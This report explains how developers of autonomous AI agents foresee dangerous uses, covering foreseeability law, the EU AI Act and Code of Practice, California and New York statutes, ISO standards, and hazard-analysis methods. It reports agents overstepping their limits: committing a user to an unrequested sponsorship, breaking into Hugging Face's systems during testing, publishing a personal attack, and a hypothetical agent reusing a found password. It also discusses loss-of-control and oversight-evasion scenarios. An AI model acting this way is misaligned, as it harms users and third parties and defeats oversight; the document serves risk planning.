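# How developers of autonomous AI anticipate dangerous uses: budgets, procedures and audits

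## What a developer is expected to foresee

An autonomous AI system, or agent, takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code shell, without a person approving each step. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sell their own agents and the models on which other companies build theirs. Regulators, courts and customers increasingly expect a developer to work out in advance how such a system could do serious harm, and to pay for preventing it. Developers organize this work around dangerous scenarios, each of which describes a chain of events leading from something a user or an agent does to a serious harm.

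### What makes an AI system autonomous

A chatbot returns text and stops, leaving its user to decide what to do with it, while an agent keeps working. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal responsibility for agents, divides an agent's run into steps: the user gives an instruction, and the agent splits it into smaller goals, picks tools, checks the results and perhaps revises the goals. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference may find that the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket. At any step, the run can differ from what the user meant or what the developer had in mind.

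It is useful to distinguish an agent's autonomy from its action-space and its capability, which usually accompany it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes autonomy (how far an agent can decide when and how to act) from action-space (which systems it may access, and whether it may change them or only read them). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without the user. A very capable model can therefore be given little autonomy. For this reason, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, with five levels named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

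Users also help decide how much an agent does without supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the company's programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turn on automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they are still monitoring its work. The median stretch of unsupervised work was about 45 seconds, but stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover a few months of use of one product, mostly for programming. Still, a developer who plans only for the default setting overlooks how many experienced users work.

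The developer of an autonomous system has to predict the system's own actions as well as those of its users. IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure. Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In IMDA's example, one agent invents an inventory figure and other agents downstream order stock based on it. The developer also cannot count on the agent to stop and ask. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran shell commands and managed files on their own, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

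*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that an agent can only become more autonomous if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. A supervisor is then less likely to catch its mistakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes the result as a transfer of control from supervision while the agent runs to rules that people set beforehand. Much of the thinking that a supervisor used to do step by step therefore has to happen before the agent starts running.

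### Four kinds of dangerous scenario

The easiest case to picture is deliberate misuse, where a user sets out to do harm with the AI. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers copied its website and collected shoppers' card details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, includes the case and notes that AI tools let criminals clone a real site in minutes and produce dozens of variants without writing code.

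Careless users cause harm without intending it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after doubts arose. People trust fluent output and don't check it, so this is a standard example of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The term means use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour or from how the system works. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabricated court opinions are a foreseeable engineering risk, though the lawyer who signs the filing remains responsible for it.

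An agent can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, even when the request is ordinary and no attacker is involved. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

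Harm can also come from the developer's own testing, before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers who list scenarios by starting from customers and their motives will miss this kind of harm, because no customer is involved.

Some real incidents fit more than one category. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had not asked for the attack, but had reportedly let the agent post freely on a blog with minimal instructions, and did not read the post before it went out. The incident therefore involved both an unrequested action and careless use. This overlap matters little to someone drawing up scenarios, since the case just appears twice, but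 it matters a good deal to anyone who has to decide who was at fault.

### What the incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD runs a second tracker, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages. Its counts are much higher, peaking at 435 in January 2026 alone, and have also risen sharply.

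Two trackers that use different methods both show an increase, so the growth in reported harm is probably real. The counts don't show how much riskier AI has become, because neither is adjusted for the growth in AI use over the same period. Human editors vet the entries in the AI Incident Database, which makes them more reliable but skews them towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. The total covers all kinds of AI systems, so it gives no rate for agents, and it may omit faults that developers catch privately. By contrast, in a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

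The individual entries are more useful to a developer than the total, because once a type of harm is on the public record, it is very hard to call it unimaginable. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler shortly after its maker, xAI, relaxed its safety filters. Critics said this design choice had made the harm predictable, though whether they were right depends on what counts as "predictable".

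### Foreseeability

Foreseeability is a standard between "someone imagined it" and "it was likely". Lawyers developed it for ordinary accidents long before AI. A leading case is *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from Australia. A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, most likely from hot metal that fell during repair work, and the fire damaged two ships. The trial judge found that competent officers would have thought such a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable.

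The Privy Council disagreed, holding that people are negligent if they take no steps against something they know or ought to know is "a real risk", as opposed to "a mere possibility" that no reasonable person would think about. In the High Court of Australia's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), Justice Mason held that any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" is real, and therefore foreseeable, even if it is extremely unlikely.

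That is a low bar, but what a developer must then do depends on how a reasonable person would respond to the risk. The Privy Council gave the example of a woman struck by a cricket ball on a quiet road. Balls had left that ground about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable, but the chance of one hitting somebody was so small that the club could reasonably do nothing. The ship's engineer had no such excuse, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and would even have saved money. A developer who foresees a scenario therefore has to decide how much to do about it, for reasons it could defend later, but doesn't have to spend a fortune on it.

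The Privy Council asked what "a properly qualified and alert chief engineer" would have realised, so the comparison for an AI company is a competent specialist. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise expects the law to hold developers to a higher standard than everyday users. The injury only has to belong to a class that someone could foresee. A developer could foresee that an agent might commit its user to something the user never authorised, even though nobody could have predicted a Davos sponsorship at 24,000 francs. IMDA lists unauthorised actions among the basic outcomes that organisations should plan for.

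Several legal scholars doubt that foreseeability is a suitable test of liability for harm caused by AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls it unclear whether the test suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that the law could usually rely on either the user's control or the developer's foresight, but agents weaken both at once. Yao accepts that failures are foreseeable as a class and that this supports some duty of care, but denies that it settles how to divide the blame afterwards. These objections are serious when foreseeability is used to decide lawsuits, but they seem weaker when it is used as a planning standard, since a developer who knows that an agent's exact steps are unpredictable has reason to plan for that. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against believing developers who confidently forecast the benefits of agents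 and then plead that nobody can forecast the harms.

*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product cases, courts routinely treat a manufacturer's internal risk assessments as evidence of the hazards it knew about. This gives companies an incentive to write less down. Holding them to what they "ought to know" reduces that incentive, though perhaps not completely. In an earlier lawsuit over the same Sydney fire, the company that had chartered the ship won on a finding that it did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that the oil could catch fire on water.

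### Who answers for what

Most agents reach their users through a chain of companies. The model developer trains the model and knows most about its abilities and recurring faults, so it is best placed to foresee problems that will appear in every product that uses the model. The deployer, the company that puts an agent into service, chooses which tools the agent gets, what it may change and when it must ask for approval. IMDA holds deploying organisations accountable for their agents' actions and advises them to grant only the access that a task needs. Users are responsible for their requests and for how they use the results, provided that someone has told them what the agent can do and which checks are left to them.

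In the Davos case, each of the three parties had a chance to prevent the harm. Heyneman could have set a spending limit. The company behind the product could have required his approval before any payment commitment, a checkpoint IMDA recommends. The model's developer could have trained the model to ask for clarification when an instruction is vague, as Anthropic says it does with Claude.

No single party sees everything. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it sees only single actions. A harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps may therefore be visible only to the deployer, who usually cannot retrain the model. The division of duties is also still changing. An updated edition of the Singapore framework, summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), separates the duties of platform providers from those of companies that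 build applications. A company that both trains the model and sells the finished agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, has both sets of duties and no separate deployer to share them.

### Who does the work, and with what

Inside a frontier developer the work falls to several functions, which companies name and divide up in different ways:

- Safety research studies how models come to behave harmfully and looks for ways to prevent or detect it.
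- Security protects the model and the company's systems from attackers, and keeps agents under test from reaching anything they shouldn't.
- Testing measures, before release, what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold up under attack.
- Monitoring watches the system in use for misuse and malfunction, and passes on what it finds.
- Ethics review judges whether a project or a customer's use is acceptable, beyond whether it is legal or technically safe.
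- Internal audit checks whether the other functions did what the company's own rules require.

Some of these expectations are also legal duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of the most advanced models in the EU: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident tracking, and security. The list does not include ethics review or internal audit, so a company has more room to decide how seriously to take those.

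A duty to foresee dangerous uses means little unless named people have the time, computing power and authority to carry it out. Someone has to spend days thinking through how an agent with access to email could go wrong. Running that agent through thousands of trial tasks takes processors that the company could otherwise use to train or sell its next model. If the trials go badly, someone must be able to delay the release, even when colleagues want to keep to the launch date. A company that provides the time and computing power but not the authority will have a record of warnings that may later serve as evidence of what it knew.

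In Stanford HAI's survey, 48% of respondents named budget constraints as a barrier to responsible AI work, and 59% named gaps in knowledge. Most respondents were ordinary companies, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier developers, which have larger budgets and different risks.

Developers also have to budget for work after launch. IMDA concedes that nobody can anticipate every risk of an agent, and that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends gradual release with continuous monitoring, which means paying staff to watch the system and act on what they see. Some residual risk remains even with safeguards in place, and IMDA asks organisations to judge whether they can tolerate it. Unless the company makes a particular person responsible for that judgement, with the power to block the release, it accepts the risk by default when it releases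 the product.

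## What laws and standards require

A developer that accepts a risk by default may still be held liable in court, because injured people can claim compensation under negligence and product liability law. Newer laws impose duties before any harm occurs. The European Union's duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, and California's since January 2026. New York's start on 1 January 2027.

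### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused their loss. Foreseeability matters to all three. The Sydney oil fire case was decided on whether the ship's engineer had fallen short, but courts also consider whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to someone in the claimant's position, and whether the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

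If a criminal uses an agent to break into a hospital's network, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the loss, but they are less willing to do so when the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. A company that tests its models for hacking ability before release would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such a crime. It could still win by showing that it took reasonable precautions, which American courts often judge by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented.

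In product liability cases, many American courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm". Makers must also warn about dangers, including some that come from misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a tyre came apart on a Ford that a drunk driver was driving at over 100 miles an hour. The tyre's maker had tested it only up to 85. A federal appeals court upheld liability for the failure to warn, because Ford had marketed the car partly on its performance and could expect buyers to drive it fast. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises an agent as able to work unattended overnight can't easily argue that leaving it unattended overnight is misuse.

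The first difficulty in applying these rules to agents is that software may not count as a product. American courts have often treated it as a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas in its output. This early ruling by a trial judge does not bind other courts.

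Proving that a better design was possible is also harder for a model than for a car. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so a claimant would have to show that different training would have prevented one particular action, and the developer holds most of the evidence. It is easier to prove that controls around the model were missing, such as payment approval in the Davos case. Heyneman would face another obstacle because he lost only money, and product liability generally covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss.

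The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use" and any ability to keep learning after sale. They can also order a company to disclose evidence. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a business whose servers an AI agent broke into would have to rely on negligence or some other ground. A companion proposal would have helped with negligence claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

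### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in much the usual way, but expressly includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" (European Commission, *Article 3*). This addition matters for agents because it covers errors that one agent passes to another, like the invented inventory figure in IMDA's example.

Foreseeable misuse matters most in the risk-management rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of such a system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its intended use, and to evaluate the risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce the risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", and test the system against metrics set beforehand.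 The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Under *Recital 65*, providers should not have to give a system additional training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages them to consider it.

The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A general agent that books flights and answers email would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

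The duties that bind frontier developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET lists four duties for providers of these models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision published by a non-profit group, adds two details. Providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. On its face, that wording requires a company to consider what its agents might do during its own tests.

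The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice

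Article 55 does not specify how a developer should carry out the assessment. To provide that guidance, independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary code, which was published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By August 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Developers that do not sign must satisfy the Commission in another way. Even for signatories, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

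The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, sets out how signatories should get from a blank page to a set of scenarios:

1. List risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The material to draw on includes incident databases, research literature, forecasts, expert interviews, and reports of near misses with the same model or similar ones.
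2. Analyse the character of each risk, such as how fast it could unfold and whether anyone could reverse it, and trace its sources. The sources listed for agents include the ability to operate autonomously, access to tools, weak human oversight and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic, and add four that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
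4. Write scenarios for each risk that show how it might come about.

Signatories then model the pathways in those scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can be labels such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

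The fourth step is the loosest. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A company could write two short scenarios about cyberattacks and argue that they suffice. The scenarios also affect how hard the company has to test. When evaluators try to bring out a model's full abilities, their skill must at least match that of the attackers in the relevant scenario, so a company whose scenarios include only amateur attackers could argue that its evaluators need only amateur skills.

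The chapter is much more specific about responsibility. It describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the commitment if it suits the level of risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risk work and must not be in charge of research or products. A board committee or similar body oversees the whole process, and an internal audit function or its equivalent supports the person who reports to that body on whether the process is adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. For a large developer, this establishes who must judge the residual risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the chief risk officer can overrule the head of product.

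The same commitment requires management to oversee the allocation of resources to these people, including staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The allocation must again be appropriate to the risk, but the chapter sets no minimum budget, headcount or share of a company's computing power.

An appendix on model evaluations comes closer to setting a budget. Testing teams should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. They should also have enough time, for example "at least 20 business days" for most risks and methods. That is a serious commitment for a company that wants to release a model next month. Because the figure is only an example, a developer with a good reason could take less time.

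The chapter requires security measures that protect a model against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no matching figure for spending on defence.

The regulator can still look into a developer's spending. Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model that describes the access and resources its evaluation teams received. An official who reads that three people had a week to test an agent for hacking ability could reasonably ask why the team didn't get more. Signatories publish only summaries of these reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET suggests that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may influence expectations outside the EU. If so, developers' resources could come under similar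 scrutiny elsewhere.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on developers publishing information. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

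A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or serious criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack.

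SB 53 thus covers agents acting alone, but only when the potential damage is enormous. The Davos sponsorship falls far below that threshold, as do ordinary scams and privacy breaches. A developer that considered only the scenarios SB 53 requires would miss most of the harm that agents have done so far.

Under California's SB 53, large developers' frameworks must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not require a public report, because SB 53 does not count this as "deployment". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act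 has the same exclusion.

The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or report required information, make false statements about catastrophic risk, or break their own frameworks. Because each company writes its own framework, the penalty for breaking it gives the company a reason to promise little. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety will also depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That is a statement of intent, but another clause preserves duties under other laws, so a company that complies with SB 53 can still lose a negligence case. The claimant could cite the company's published framework, much as claimants in product cases cite internal risk assessments.

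New York's RAISE Act will be nearly the same as California's law, with somewhat stricter enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws also cover developers' internal use of their models. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amendments in March 2026 cut the Act's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a developer will pay at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and at most $3 million for each later violation. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

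The amendments that reduced the fines in New York's RAISE Act also appear to have removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained the ban, but Morrison Foerster's list of duties under the amended act does not. Those duties are mainly to write down a process, publish it and follow it. The act also requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of the state office that will enforce it, but it does not set how much they must spend on their own safety work.

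### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005

International standards go into more detail about internal procedure, although they are voluntary unless a customer or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers the management system through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must determine and provide the resources this system needs. An annex of controls covers documentation of the data, tools, computing and people behind each AI system, and the organisation must justify leaving out any control. It must also assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies.

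ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system, including when to do and repeat the assessment, who should be responsible, which sensitive uses call for closer review, and who approves the result. It contains only recommendations, but outside auditors can certify a company against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as they did for Anthropic in early 2025. A certificate is evidence that the company has a working procedure. It is little evidence that a particular agent is safe, and it does not in itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

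### Spending and the cost of compliance

None of these instruments sets a minimum for money, staff or compute, but a budget can still be too small to be lawful. A signatory of the Code that cannot show that a model's risks are acceptable has to reduce them or hold the model back, and either may be expensive. Negligence law requires no particular process, but a court can find after an accident that a reasonable company would have done more. Without a set minimum, a small budget is harder to challenge in advance, especially in California and New York, where regulators mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises.

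Companies object that even these duties are too burdensome. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill as drafted would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough specificity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature had already agreed to changes, which Andrews attributes partly to pressure from the technology industry (*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Meta refused to sign the EU Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Writing reports for several regulators also takes time that staff could spend testing models.

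Defenders reply that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. California's Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets them put the required disclosures in the model documentation they already publish. If compliance took, hypothetically, 20 full-time staff at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $8 million a year. That would be 1.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

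The defenders seem to have the better case on total cost, but the objection is stronger on duplication. A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model could require a report to the AI Office within five days under the Code, and possibly separate reports to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under different definitions. The Code's drafters also warned that the EU's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced. These problems are reasons to adopt common forms and better thresholds, not to do less testing. California and New York can already accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, if the federal government adopts any. A federal statute could also displace the state laws, and President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework in an executive order of December 2025.

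The table shows the position at the end of 2026.

| Instrument | What a developer must foresee | Are resources mentioned? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Real risks of a kind that a competent specialist would recognise | No, but a court may find that the company should have done more | Courts, when an injured party sues |
| Product liability | Foreseeable risks of the design and, in many cases, foreseeable misuse | No | Courts, when an injured party sues |
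| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems; postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse | Not in this article | National authorities, once the duties apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Systemic risks from development, sale and use | No | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Four set risks and any other systemic risk identified, each with scenarios | Yes: staff, money, information and compute, with no amounts | European Commission, when it checks a signatory's compliance with the Act |
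| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | No | California Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Only a fee that funds the regulator | New York Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Effects of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse on people and societies | Yes: whatever the management system needs, with no amounts | Certification auditors and customers |
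| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary guidance) | Benefits and harms of intended and unintended uses | Guidance on allocating responsibility, with no amounts | Nobody |

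## Finding dangerous scenarios before they happen

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write scenarios but lets each company decide how to find them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have worked on this problem for decades, and AI companies can borrow many of their techniques. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten of them for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Developers have been slow to adopt such techniques, at least in public. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

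Whichever techniques a company chooses, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. Describe the system and everything it can reach.
2. List who and what it could harm.
3. Generate scenarios that connect the system to those harms.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is.
5. Rank the scenarios.
6. Give each one an owner and a review date.
7. Reopen the list when the model, its tools or its users change.

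### What the agent can reach and whom it could harm

Suppose a company sells a coding agent with web access, similar to several real products, and that customers and staff run it a million times a year. A risk analyst needs an inventory of which files the agent can read or change, which commands it can run, which web addresses it can contact, whose account it uses, and which other agents act on its output. For each entry, the analyst notes whether anyone could undo a mistake and who would notice it. An agent advertised as fixing bugs and looking things up online may be able to send any request to any public server, and the files it reads may include passwords that programmers left there years ago.

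The inventory also has to cover people and procedures. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how a typical frontier developer might lose control of a coding agent that its own staff use. Their model includes the agent and the company's code, but also the engineer who directs the agent and the safety team that can shut it down. They had to work from public documents, which mostly describe how companies intend the work to be done. An analyst inside the company can watch how it is actually done, including how engineers approve the agent's changes when they are busy.

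Developers can identify possible harms by starting with the people an agent affects. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* for an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. They list everyone the agent affects, including colleagues who never use it, then identify what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. From this loss they derive a scenario in which the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals the appointment when it emails colleagues to move a meeting.

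Carlucci and colleagues define six losses from the developer's point of view, such as losing intellectual property or control of its own code, and acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. The list for the coding agent should also include losses to companies that have no contract with the developer or its customers, because the agent could break into their systems too.

### Techniques for generating scenarios

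The scenario "the agent could be used for hacking" is too vague to act on. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. In one possible scenario for the coding agent, a programmer has left a supplier's password in a test file, and a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent tries the password on the supplier's live server, the firewall allows the connection, and the agent changes real orders.

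The simplest way to anticipate deliberate misuse is to draw up a grid of actors, aims and means. The actors might be a bored teenager, a criminal gang, a dismissed employee and a government hacking unit. The aims might be money, spying, revenge and disruption, and the means the agent's command line, its web access and its ability to publish software. Many of the 48 combinations are implausible, but someone who has to fill in or cross out every cell will consider cases they would otherwise have skipped. Koessler and Schuett describe a similar grid that Google DeepMind researchers drew up for AI accidents, with gaps where the researchers found no published scenario. A misuse grid would never produce the Davos sponsorship, because nobody in that story meant any harm.

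Published lists of failures and harms can help developers think of possible accidents. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) lists 14 ways an agent can fail, such as acting without confirmation or trusting a tool's output without checking it, and 10 kinds of harm that can result. Many lists predate agents, so the choice of list matters. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) finds that agent risks map well onto a few frameworks from 2025 and 2026 but only thinly onto the others it covers.

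In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail and trace what would follow. In the coding agent, the filter that removes passwords from files might not recognise a new format, or an approval request might expire and count as approved. FMEA is good at finding ordinary faults like these, but weaker at finding harm that occurs when every part works. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then post a public message, with permission to do both. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA because they were looking for harm that arises from how components interact.

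Fault trees work in the other direction, starting from the harm and tracing it back to its causes. Event trees run forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Suppose that the harm at the top of the tree is the coding agent entering another company's system. Four things must all happen, with these invented probabilities:

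- The agent comes across another company's credential, such as a password or access key (1 run in 1,000).
- It tries to use the credential (1 time in 100).
- The credential still works (40%).
- The network allows the connection (50%).

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives one attempt per 100,000 runs, and multiplying the last two gives a 20% chance of success. The tree also shows where to intervene, since blocking the connection would prevent the harm whatever the agent did.

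Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if each one takes the earlier steps into account. A customer who leaves passwords lying around probably has a badly configured network too, so the 50% has to describe customers like that, not the average customer. Safeguards may also fail together. If a second agent built on the same model reviews the first one's work, both may overlook the same flaw. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this kind of failure as "monoculture collapse." Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault and event trees alone can reveal much about catastrophic AI risks, because the trees reduce complicated interactions to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. The trees seem better suited to a narrow event like the break-in.

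In scenario workshops, people from different parts of a company work through possible futures. Koessler and Schuett suggest that participants first list emergencies, such as a stolen model or one that escapes onto the internet, and then work out what would follow. They also recommend the fishbone method, in which a group takes one bad outcome and keeps asking how it might come about. For example, they ask whether the model ever goes unchecked, such as during a shift change between researchers. Workshops cost little and draw on knowledge that nobody has written down, but their results depend heavily on who attends. A workshop without anyone from customer support will probably miss what customers do with the agent.

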